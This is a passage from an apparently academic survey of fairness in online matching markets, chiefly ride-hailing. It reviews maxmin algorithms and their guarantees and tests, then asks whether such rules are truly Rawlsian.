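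The method guarantees at least α/*e* of the highest possible profit and β/*e* of the highest possible fairness. With equal weights, this is 18 per cent of each. The factor 1/*e* is lower than 0.63 because a driver may now be unavailable for two reasons. After a fraction *s* of the hour, the chance that the driver has not yet taken a ride is at least *e*^(−*s*), and the chance that they can still refuse one without being suspended is at least 1 − *s*. The average of *e*^(−*s*)(1 − *s*) over the hour is 1/*e*.

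Profit and fairness can conflict. Suppose a platform has only one driver, who always accepts one type of rider, almost always refuses many others, and is suspended after one refusal. The profit plan reserves the driver for the first type, while the fairness plan directs nearly every offer to the others. Nanda and colleagues use this case to show that if a method's probabilities of picking each driver stay fixed as riders arrive, its profit and fairness ratios cannot add up to more than 0.63.

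The method was tested on New York taxi trips from one evening rush hour, with 48 types of driver and 24 types of request. At almost every setting, it was more profitable and fairer than a rule that always picked the available driver most likely to accept. Picking drivers at random was reasonably fair, but some settings of the method were both fairer and more profitable.

### Protecting drivers from cancellations

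Xu and Xu study the opposite problem, which arises at quiet times when riders are scarce. A rider can cancel after seeing a driver's name and photograph, and the platform can then offer other drivers one at a time until the rider accepts one or loses patience. A driver type's share is its expected number of rides per driver. This counts rides of any length equally, so it is only a rough measure of income.

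The paper's best method guarantees about 0.46α of the highest possible profit and 0.46β of the highest possible fairness. Measured against the linear programs, no method can guarantee more than 0.51 of either, or fractions of the two that add up to more than 1.

Protecting drivers in this way can leave riders much worse off. Suppose a rider always accepts one driver, accepts a second driver only 10 per cent of the time, and leaves after one cancellation. Offering the first driver every time produces one ride per request. The maxmin fair plan offers the second driver 91 per cent of the time, so each driver expects 0.09 rides per request. The expected total falls from 1 ride per request to 0.18, so most requests end without a ride.

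Xu and Xu tested a simpler version of their method on New York trips from a quiet afternoon hour. A greedy rule that always offered the rider to the driver type with the lowest matching rate so far seemed fairer at every setting, but it has no proven guarantee.

If the platform cares only about fairness to drivers, stronger guarantees are possible. *Fairness Maximization among Offline Agents in Online-Matching Markets* gives methods with ratios of at least 0.725 for individual drivers and 0.719 for groups.

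### When serving everyone is unfair

In *Group-level Fairness Maximization in Online Bipartite Matching*, Ma, Xu and Xu (2020) leave out profit and refusals and try only to raise the lowest service rate among groups of riders. Even then, a platform may have to turn away riders it could serve.

Suppose a city has 100 drivers and 100 small districts. Each district averages one request every 100 hours, and only one particular driver can reach that district. The city centre has 99 requests an hour, which any driver can serve. A platform that knew all the requests in advance could serve almost everyone, because the districts rarely need more than a few drivers.

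If a platform without this knowledge must serve every rider it can, centre riders use up the drivers steadily over the hour. The average driver is free for only half the hour, so the platform serves at most about half of the requests in some district. In this example, the platform does best by turning away every centre rider for the first 27 per cent of the hour and accepting them all afterwards. It then serves about 73 per cent of requests (exactly √3 − 1) in both the centre and the districts.

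No method can guarantee a higher ratio than this, and a method that never turns away a rider it could serve can guarantee only half. Sampling from a plan guarantees 63 per cent, and more when many drivers are interchangeable. When supply equals demand, the guarantee is 87 per cent with at least 10 drivers of every type and 96 per cent with at least 100. It also approaches 100 per cent when supply is far above or far below demand, at least if each group contains only one type of rider. In a severe shortage, a guarantee near 100 per cent still means poor service for everyone, because the platform could do little better even with full knowledge.

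If all drivers are interchangeable, the platform has no reason to turn riders away early, so first come, first served is optimal. Ma and Xu also report this result in *Promoting Fairness Among Dynamic Agents in Online-Matching Markets*.

These results use a *long-run* measure, which divides a group's average number of rides by its average number of requests, so a group can do badly on some days if it does well on others. Ma and colleagues also define a *short-run* measure, which averages each day's lowest service rate over many days. This is closer to fairness ex post, although it still uses a rider's chance of being served that day rather than whether the rider is served. When one driver is available and one request arrives on average, no online method can guarantee more than 94 per cent of the best short-run score.

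One test of the long-run methods used Chicago ride-hailing trips from September 2020. When each pair of origin and destination counted as a separate group, sampling was fairer than two standard methods at every level of supply. When each group combined all trips to the same area, a simple greedy method did best if drivers and requests were few. The new methods did better than the greedy one once there were more than about five of every type of driver and rider.

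### Three parties, three plans

*Rawlsian Fairness in Online Bipartite Matching* (Esmaeili, Duppala and colleagues, 2022) combines fairness to drivers, fairness to riders and platform profit. In its model, either side can refuse an offer, and each values a match differently. A driver may want a long trip that starts nearby, while the rider may care only about how soon the driver arrives.

Let Dᵤ be the utility that driver *u* receives and Rₜ the utility of the rider who arrives in round *t*, with zero for anyone who is not matched. We write E for an expected value. *Group fairness* to drivers is the lowest average utility of any group *g*:

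min over *g* of E[sum of Dᵤ over the drivers in *g*] / (number of drivers in *g*).

For riders it is

min over *g* of E[sum of Rₜ over the riders in *g*] / E[number of riders in *g*].

*Individual fairness* is the lowest expected utility of any one driver, or of the rider in any one round:

min over *u* of E[Dᵤ], and min over *t* of E[Rₜ].

The individual measure for riders gives less protection than its name suggests. It protects riders who arrive at a bad time but not those who live in a neglected district, because E[Rₜ] averages over everyone who might arrive in round *t*. Suppose half of all requests come from a district that the platform never serves, and every other rider gets a utility of 1. The expected utility is 0.5 in every round, so no round looks worse than another, even though half of the riders have no chance of a ride.

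The platform solves three linear programs. For each possible match *e*, let xₑ be the average number of offers and pₑ the chance that both sides accept. The match is worth oₑ to the platform, dₑ to the driver and rₑ to the rider. The programs are:

- *Profit*: maximise the sum of oₑpₑxₑ over all matches.
- *Drivers*: maximise the smallest group average, where a group's average is the sum of dₑpₑxₑ over its drivers' matches, divided by the number of drivers in the group.
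- *Riders*: do the same for groups of riders, with rₑ in place of dₑ.

All three have the same constraints. We can split common rider types so that each type arrives once per period on average. Each driver and each rider type has at most one accepted match on average, and receives at most k offers if they would leave after k refusals. Each xₑ is between 0 and 1. To maximise the smallest average, the platform finds the highest level that every group's average can reach at once, as in max-min programming.

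When a rider arrives, the platform takes these steps:

1. It follows the profit plan with probability α, the drivers' plan with probability β or the riders' plan with probability γ. These add up to at most 1, and with any remaining probability it turns the rider away.
2. It draws a list of drivers from the chosen plan. Each driver is on the list with probability xₑ, and the list is never longer than the rider's patience allows.
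3. It goes through the list in random order and tries each driver who is still available, until a match succeeds.

### What the three parties can count on

If the distribution of arrivals stays the same throughout the period, the method guarantees at least α/(2*e*) of the highest possible profit, β/(2*e*) of the highest possible fairness to driver groups and γ/(2*e*) of the highest possible fairness to rider groups. As in the method of Nanda and colleagues, the factor 1/*e* arises because drivers may be busy or may have left. The extra 1/2 arises because the rider may accept a driver earlier on the list. The probability of this is at most 1/2, because the plan gives a rider at most one match on average and each other driver comes earlier half of the time.

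With equal weights, each party's guarantee is 1/(6*e*), or about 6 per cent. If a plan made only for drivers could give the worst-off group an average utility of 100, the combined method guarantees the worst-off group an average of at least 6.

The guarantees rise to α/2, β/2 and γ/2 if nobody refuses an offer, even if the distribution changes from round to round, provided the platform knows how it changes. With equal weights, this is about 17 per cent for each party. A fixed distribution is a special case of a changing one, so the improvement comes from the absence of refusals.

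The platform makes each match with half its planned probability. At any time, the chance that a driver is busy is then at most 1/2, so the driver is free often enough for the platform to make later matches at the same reduced rate. The platform estimates how often each driver is free by simulating the earlier rounds many times.

When nobody refuses, the same ratios hold for individual fairness. The proof treats each driver as a group of one and all the riders who might arrive in a given round as a single group.

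### Why the ratios cannot add up to more than 1

In an example from Esmaeili and colleagues, any of three drivers can serve any of three rider types, and everyone accepts every offer. Each match is worth 1 to either the driver, the rider or the platform, and nothing to the other two. The table shows which party benefits from each match.

| | Rider type 1 | Rider type 2 | Rider type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
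| Driver 1 | Platform | Rider | Driver |
| Driver 2 | Driver | Platform | Rider |
| Driver 3 | Rider | Driver | Platform |

The platform can make at most three matches. It needs all three whether the goal is to maximise its profit, give every driver a utility of 1, or give every rider type a utility of 1. A match used for one goal contributes nothing to the others, so the three ratios add up to at most 1. If the platform treats the goals equally, none of the ratios can exceed 1/3.

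This limit would hold even if the platform knew all the requests in advance, because it comes from the conflict of interests rather than uncertainty. Without refusals, the guarantee is 1/6, and better online methods might raise it as far as 1/3. With refusals, the guarantee is only 0.06, which leaves more room for improvement.

The limit applies to what a method can guarantee in every case. If drivers, riders and the platform want similar matches, all three ratios can be high at once.

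### Groups against individuals

A rule that is fair to groups can be very unfair to individuals, even when the platform considers only drivers. Suppose a group has two drivers, and one rider arrives. The ride is worth 1 to the first driver and 99 to the second.

Group fairness always gives the ride to the second driver, which maximizes the group's average but leaves the first driver with nothing. Individual fairness gives the ride to the first driver with probability 0.99 and to the second with probability 0.01, so that each expects 0.99. The group's average falls from 49.5 to 0.99, a loss of 98 per cent.

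A compromise gives up about as much of one kind of fairness as it gains of the other. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee ratios for the two that sum to more than 1. The two conflict because group fairness applies the maxmin rule only between groups. Within each group it maximises average utility, so with only one group it is the same as the utilitarian rule.

The group objective is still useful for countering discrimination against a whole group, but it guarantees nothing to a driver who earns very little in a well-paid group.

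### A test on New York taxi trips

Esmaeili and colleagues tested the version with refusals and group fairness on taxi trips from 31 January 2013, between 7 and 8 p.m. They ran 100 trials, each with 49 drivers and 172 requests drawn at random, and repeated the method 100 times in each trial.

Trip length served as the platform's profit. A rider's utility fell with the distance to the driver, and a driver's utility was the trip length minus that distance. The utilities were then adjusted by a constant so that none was negative.

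The table gives each result as a fraction of the best possible value for that goal. The *greedy* rules assign each ride without planning ahead. The rule for drivers finds the group with the lowest average utility so far and offers the ride to the driver in that group who would gain most. The rule for profit chooses the driver with the highest expected profit, and the rule for riders chooses the driver with the highest expected utility for the rider.

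| Method | Profit | Fairness to drivers | Fairness to riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit plan only (α = 1) | 0.595 | 0.398 | 0.384 |
| Greedy for profit | 0.431 | 0.549 | 0.503 |
| Drivers' plan only (β = 1) | 0.517 | 0.571 | 0.440 |
| Greedy for drivers | 0.371 | 0.609 | 0.563 |
| Riders' plan only (γ = 1) | 0.252 | 0.353 | 0.574 |
| Greedy for riders | 0.316 | 0.504 | 0.513 |
| Profit and drivers (α = β = 0.5) | 0.564 | 0.498 | 0.410 |
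| Profit and riders (α = γ = 0.5) | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.509 |

The planned method's results are all far above its guarantees, which are at most 0.18. In every row the three ratios add up to more than 1, so the parties' interests conflicted much less than in the example with three drivers. With α = 0.5 and β = γ = 0.25, both fairness ratios were about 0.5, but the ratio for drivers or riders fell to about 0.4 when the platform gave that side no weight.

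The planned method earned more profit than the greedy rule for profit and was fairer to riders than the greedy rule for riders. But the greedy rule for drivers was fairer to drivers than the drivers' plan, at 0.609 against 0.571. It was also almost as fair to riders as the riders' plan, and earned more profit than that plan. But it has no guarantee, and the platform cannot adjust it to favour profit.

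The test provides little evidence about discrimination. The taxi records do not identify anyone's demographic group, so Esmaeili and colleagues randomly labelled 70 per cent of drivers and riders as advantaged and the rest as disadvantaged. They set the chance of acceptance by hand at 0.6 between two advantaged people, 0.3 between two disadvantaged people and 0.1 otherwise. They also had to invent the drivers' positions. Random labels remove any link between a person's group and where they live or travel, and in a real city such links may be a major reason some groups get worse service.

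Both Nanda and colleagues and Xu and Xu also assigned race artificially and started from the same acceptance rates, which they then raised to between 0.55 and 0.8. The New York data also include only completed trips, not failed attempts to get a taxi, so the tests may leave out the riders whom a maxmin rule should help first.

### Refusals on real platforms

The guarantees assume that people's chances of accepting an offer stay the same whatever the platform does. Nanda and colleagues describe reports that suggest otherwise. Platforms hide a rider's destination until the driver accepts, and suspend drivers who cancel too often. Some drivers respond by starting the trip just before they reach the rider, to see the destination, while others delay until the rider cancels. If a platform sent more unpopular requests to such drivers, the acceptance rates in its plan might no longer hold.

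*Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lyft handles refusals. Lyft matches riders and drivers every few seconds. It scores each possible match on factors such as the expected pickup time, the driver's pay and how busy the driver has been. It then tries to maximise the total score. This objective is utilitarian, but including pay and how busy drivers have been could make it favour some drivers who have had little work.

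Lyft's standard system offers each request to one driver at a time, so every refusal makes the rider wait longer. In simulations based on Lyft's data, Ekbatani and colleagues found that notifying several drivers at once shortened waits and increased both the number and the average quality of matches. They assumed that drivers would accept requests as often as before. Faster matching might help riders whom many drivers refuse, but the researchers did not report separate results for the worst-off riders or drivers.

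The companion paper, *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (2026), presents a method that chooses which drivers to notify by solving a linear program and sampling from the solution, much like the methods above. The method guarantees 63 per cent of the highest possible expected score in one round of matching. This is far above the 6 per cent that Esmaeili and colleagues guarantee each party, but the 63 per cent guarantee covers only one objective and a few seconds of demand.

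*HCRide* (2025) combines fairness to passengers with drivers' preferences. A platform can also protect drivers without changing who gets which ride, by redistributing income afterwards. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* tested this in simulations. At one setting, drivers who doubled the value of their work earned 80 per cent more on average, so they still had a strong reason to work. The worst-off driver made at least $2,500 at every setting, although the theoretical guarantee never exceeded $1,500. The guarantee is lower because it covers the case where one driver earns all the income before redistribution, which rarely happens in practice.

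## Is maxmin matching Rawlsian?

Researchers often call maxmin rules for matching "Rawlsian", as Esmaeili and colleagues do in the title of their paper on drivers and riders. Like Rawls's difference principle, these rules give priority to the people who have least. But Rawls proposed that principle for the basic institutions of a society, and denied that his theory covers the division of a given stock of goods among known people, which is the usual matching problem. A maxmin rule may still be right for jobs, kidneys or rides, but Rawls's authority can't justify it.

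The name "Rawlsian" partly reflects a confusion between the difference principle and maximin as a rule of choice. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), which concerns search and recommendation systems, takes Rawls to argue that people who don't know which share they will get prefer the allocation whose smallest share is largest. It calls this the difference principle and defines it as maximin. Rawls did use the name "maximin criterion" in 1974, when writing for economists. But he avoids it in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, partly because it wrongly suggests that the main argument for the principle depends on extreme aversion to risk. The principle is also simplified outside computer science. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), it is usually interpreted as leximin, even though Rawls had the least advantaged group as a whole in mind.

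### Four differences

| | Maxmin matching | Rawls's difference principle |
|---|---|---|
| What it governs | One allocation, or one platform's allocations over a period | A society's basic institutions |
| What it measures | Chances of a match, or the utility of a match | Income, wealth and other primary goods |
| Who is worst off | The person or group with the lowest share in this market | A social class, judged by its members' prospects in life |
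| What takes precedence | Usually nothing | Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity |

The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, lists the institutions Rawls had in mind: a political constitution, an independent judiciary, legal forms of property, an economic structure and the family. Together they shape people's prospects from birth. One round of a kidney exchange, however much it matters to the patients, does not do this, and nor does one hour of ride-hailing.

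Rawls measures people's positions by the primary goods they can expect to have, and deliberately ignores how much satisfaction people get from those goods. Two drivers with the same income are equally well off in this respect, even if one hates long trips. Matching models usually count such preferences as part of a driver's utility.

What maxmin fairness recommends can depend on how shares are measured. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, imagine ten people who each need five units of food to survive, when only 40 units are available. Maxmin fairness divides the food equally if a share is a number of units, so everyone gets four units and all ten die. If a share is instead a chance of survival, each person gets an 80 per cent chance, and eight people live.

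For Rawls, the least advantaged are a class, such as unskilled workers, represented by a typical member. A matching algorithm compares people only by the shares in its own records. Suppose one driver has a well-paid day job and has earned $20 on the platform today, while another has no other income and has earned $50. A maxmin rule gives the next trip to the driver with the day job.

Rawls also puts fair opportunity before the difference principle. Suppose a company could raise everybody's pay, including women's, by closing its senior posts to women. A maxmin rule applied to pay would justify this, but Rawls forbids it. He adds that the people excluded would be right to feel unjustly treated even though they gained.

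### Dividing a given stock of goods

Rawls uses the term *allocative justice* for problems of dividing a given collection of goods among particular people with known needs and desires. These people did not produce the goods and are not already cooperating with each other. *Allocative justice* (Mandle and Reidy, 2014) gives the example of a wealthy person choosing which charities to include in a will. No charity has a prior claim to the money, so the person can simply compare the needs each one serves.

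In such cases, Rawls writes, it is natural to share the goods according to needs and desires, or even to maximise total satisfaction. He does not recommend maximin. If someone asks in the abstract whether one division of a given stock among known people is better than another, "there is simply no answer to this question" in his theory.

This follows from his view of how a just distribution comes about. When one person cuts a cake and takes the last piece, everyone knows in advance that equal shares are fair, and the procedure produces them. But in fair betting, no distribution of winnings is right in advance, and whatever results is fair because people actually placed the bets under fair conditions. Rawls wants the distribution of income to work like fair betting, with just institutions providing the fair conditions. Nobody then needs to check every wage or sale, and he calls it a mistake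 to require each transaction to be just in isolation.

The fair lottery for matching has features of both perfect and pure procedural justice. The chances are like Rawls's example of dividing a cake, since a planner can define the fair ones in advance and compute them exactly. The draw is like his example of betting, since an applicant who loses has no complaint if the odds were fair and the planner really held the draw.

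Another difference is that incentives to produce, which justify unequal pay in Rawls's theory, have no counterpart in most matching problems. The stock of jobs or kidneys is fixed, so one person's better chance does nothing for anyone else. In the earlier example with four applicants, the fair lottery always gives A job 1, which neither harms nor helps the others. This lottery and the one that sometimes leaves job 1 empty are therefore equally good under the usual form of the difference principle, because the lowest chance is 2/3 in both.

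Only the leximin version of the principle requires the planner to give A the job. Leximin is the central rule in the matching literature, but Rawls, who stated it, thought a society would hardly ever need it, because when the better-off can gain a lot, there will be some way to help the worse-off too. There is no such way here, because A cannot share a job that nobody else is qualified to do.

Some matching problems fit Rawls's description of allocative justice better than others. An agency distributing ventilators fits it fairly well. A ride-hailing platform fits it less well, because drivers help produce the income that the platform divides and plan their work around its rules, so they are already part of a cooperative scheme. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) argues that Rawls's principles should apply to companies, because companies are part of society and their actions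 seriously affect its structure.

That is a good reason to expect companies to support just institutions, but it doesn't follow that each of their decisions must satisfy the difference principle. A government could, for example, tax platforms and use the money to raise the incomes of the poorest. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, considers it an open question whether principles for a society's basic structure can support fairness measures for much narrower decisions. The case for applying the difference principle is strongest for something like a national system that assigns every child a school place, because such a system shapes people's prospects in life.

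### Choosing a matching rule behind a veil

A designer could still use Rawls's original position and ask which rule drivers and riders would choose if they did not know who they would be. But the analogy has problems with how to treat risk, who counts as a claimant and how to define the worst-off.

A driver's choice between dispatch rules rarely meets the conditions under which Rawls thought maximin reasonable, such as having little to gain above a secure minimum. Suppose one rule pays $10 per assignment and another pays $5 or $25 with equal probability. Maximin favors the first rule. But over 1,000 independent assignments, the first pays $10,000 and the second pays about $15,000, with a standard deviation of about $316, so even a cautious driver would choose the second.

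This argument depends on bad luck averaging out. If some drivers always get $5 because of where they live, repetition does not help them, and a driver behind the veil of ignorance has more reason to be cautious. Caution is also easier to defend for kidney patients, who may get only one chance of a transplant. But the exchange programme can calculate their chances, whereas the parties in Rawls's original position have no basis for estimating theirs.

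Rawls also has little trouble deciding who counts, because his principles are for all the members of a society, whereas a platform has no such natural boundary. Suppose a platform can choose between two policies. The first gives drivers and riders 5 each and local residents 1, because of the extra traffic. The second gives drivers and riders 4 each and residents 3. Maximin picks the first policy if only drivers and riders count, and the second if residents count as well.

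Assessing fairness within too narrow a group can leave out the people who most need help. Anna Katrine Jørgensen and Anders Søgaard argue that the usual Rawlsian definition of fairness in AI leaves loopholes of this kind. Developers can design a product for the people most ready to adopt it, on the grounds that others will benefit later. They can also test it on a representative sample of current users, which omits people who cannot use it yet.

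Both loopholes exist in matching. Suppose a platform serves 90, 80 and 30 per cent of requests in three districts. If it withdraws from the worst-served district and stops counting requests there, its lowest service rate rises from 30 to 80 per cent, although nobody is better off. A maxmin rule therefore needs a list of claimants that the planner cannot shorten to raise its score.

Even with a fixed list, a planner must decide what makes someone worst off. On almost any day, some driver will spend money on fuel and get no trips. If that driver loses $10, a maximin rule applied to each day's net earnings would favour closing the platform, because that would raise the lowest result from −$10 to zero. Rawls avoids such conclusions by comparing the prospects of representative people instead of individual results. Matching researchers can do something similar by using expected shares or group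 averages.

### When fair decisions add up badly

Franke (2024) argues in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* that satisfying the difference principle in each separate decision does not guarantee that a society satisfies it overall. This problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the claimants and the measure.

Suppose two people face two decisions, and their shares add up.

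| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1, equal option | 2 | 2 |
| Decision 1, unequal option | 1 | 6 |
| Decision 2, equal option | 2 | 2 |
| Decision 2, unequal option | 6 | 1 |
| Total if maximin decides each time | 4 | 4 |
| Total with both unequal options | 7 | 7 |

Maximin picks the equal option both times, because 2 is more than 1. Each person ends up with 4, although both could have had 7, so the two "fair" decisions together are not Pareto efficient.

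A lottery within each decision does not solve the problem. In decision 1, any chance of the unequal option lowers person 1's expected share below 2. Tracking past shares does not help either. Once both people have 2, the second decision offers totals of (4, 4) or (8, 3), and maximin again picks the equal option. The planner has to consider both decisions together, which requires knowing that the second one will come. If the planner chooses the unequal option first and the second decision never comes, person 1 is left with 1.

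The problem arises because a different person is worst off in each decision. If person 1 were worst off under every option in both decisions, maximin would give person 1 as much as possible each time. Person 1 would then have the highest total that any combination of options allows and would still be worst off overall, so deciding separately would also make the lowest total as high as possible. Local maximin is therefore more reliable when the same people do badly repeatedly, as Rawls's least advantaged class does, than when different people do badly each time.

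Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, show that proportional division and a rule that minimises people's shortfalls have the same weakness, and offer a proof that every non-trivial theory of fairness has it. For example, suppose A and B each claim 10 units from a supply of 10, and each gets 5. Then 30 more units arrive, and only B claims and receives them. Both divisions are proportional, but A has received 50 per cent of their total claim and B has received 87.5 per cent. Giving A 8 of the first 10 units would have brought both to 80 per cent.

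The utilitarian rule avoids this problem when utilities simply add up across decisions, because choosing the highest total each time gives the highest total overall. But this works only because the rule ignores who gets what. Maximin's failure to aggregate is therefore a weak reason to prefer another theory of fair shares, and a stronger reason to look at many decisions together.

A published response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), agrees that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair, and supports this with examples and simulations. It suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income might do more. Although the response also criticises the limits of Rawls's philosophy, these proposals address fairness at the level of society as a whole, as Rawls intended. They do not help a hospital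 or platform make its own decisions in the meantime.

A single platform can reduce the problem by considering what each person receives in total over many rounds, as some repeated matching methods do. Separate organisations cannot do this without sharing information. A job programme and a housing programme may each choose an equal option, unaware that two unequal options would have balanced out and left everyone better off.

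### The case for minimising the largest error

Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, defend a Rawlsian rule for algorithms that make predictions, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. They argue that developers, much like political philosophers before Rawls, face many competing definitions of fairness and have no compelling reason to pick one. They adopt Rawls's argument from the veil of ignorance and interpret maximin for a prediction model as minimizing the largest error.

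In Barsotti and Koçer's example, a bank predicts defaults for ten people based on whether each person has had an education loan, has a permanent job contract, has travelled abroad and lives in a suburb. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is at least 40 per cent. One disabled person repaid their loan, but the model estimates their chance of default at 47.5 per cent, mainly because four other people from the suburb defaulted. When Barsotti and Koçer double this person's weight in fitting the model, the estimate falls to 31.1 per cent and the model classifies all ten people correctly.

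They compare this with equalising approval rates between two ethnic groups. The original model approves all five members of one group and none of the other. To raise the second group's approval rate to 80 per cent of the first's, the bank would have to approve four people in the second group, at least three of whom would default. Minimising the largest error avoids this, and the bank does not need to know anyone's ethnicity or disability. It can also help people whose disadvantage nobody has thought to record.

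However, seven other people's errors grow, and the sum of all ten errors rises from 1.43 to 1.56. The formal definition also differs from the method. Barsotti and Koçer call a model fair if it does not make more systematic errors for any subgroup than for the others. Read literally, this definition favours error rates of 25 per cent for both groups over rates of 10 and 20 per cent, while minimising the largest error favours 10 and 20.

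The example also involves no real conflict of interest. All four people who defaulted lived in the suburb and had never had an education loan, and nobody else fitted that description. A model that combined these two facts would have made no errors. Better predictions can sometimes help everyone in this way, but they can't give the same job to two applicants who both want it.

*From fair predictions to just decisions?* treats fairness as a property of predictions and justice as a property of the rule that allocates goods. Complaints about unequal error rates, or about facts that indirectly reveal someone's ethnicity, concern predictions, so they affect matching only when it relies on predictions, such as a driver's chance of accepting a ride. If a platform underestimates how often drivers accept riders from one district, it may send too few offers there even though its matching rule is fair,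 and reducing the largest prediction error would help. Objections about the list of claimants, the definition of the worst-off and the failure to aggregate concern the allocation of goods, so they apply to matching directly.

### Defending maximin locally

A hospital or platform can justify a maxmin rule without claiming that Rawls would have endorsed it. Hertweck and colleagues describe the difference principle as maximin applied in one context, and argue that different patterns of distribution may be reasonable in others. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* similarly draws on the social theorist Jon Elster's idea of *local justice*, in which moderately general principles guide particular kinds of allocation.

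The local case for maxmin is strong in ordinary bipartite matching, where every match counts equally. The fair lottery does not reduce the number of matches, the chances it gives people are Lorenz dominant, and people cannot improve their chances by lying. A planner can defend the lottery on these grounds without taking a view on society's basic institutions. Otsuka's argument from comparing people's complaints can also apply to two patients who need the same kidney, since it depends on what each stands to lose.

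The case for applying maxmin locally is weaker when matches differ in value, because a small gain for the worst-off may then require large losses for others. The planner has to explain why that gain should come first in this setting. A rule that gives the worst-off extra weight but not absolute priority may be easier to defend.

Local rules also need a check on which groups bear the shortfall when a method misses its target. Hertweck and colleagues point out that real systems never achieve an ideal distribution exactly, and that the deviations may fall mostly on one group. Suppose everyone's fair chance of a match is 60 per cent, and an approximate method guarantees each person at least half of that. The method could meet this guarantee while always giving one ethnic group a 60 per cent chance and another 30 per cent. A planner using an approximate or online method should therefore compare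 results across groups as well as checking the guaranteed minimum.

Even a local rule that works perfectly leaves some injustices in place. Barsotti and Koçer accept that no algorithm can fix structural injustice by itself, though they think theirs can keep it from getting worse. Michelson adds that some harms do not involve treating one person worse than another. If sellers' pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high, every customer pays too much. Similarly, a platform could take an excessive cut of every fare and divide the rest among its drivers by leximin.
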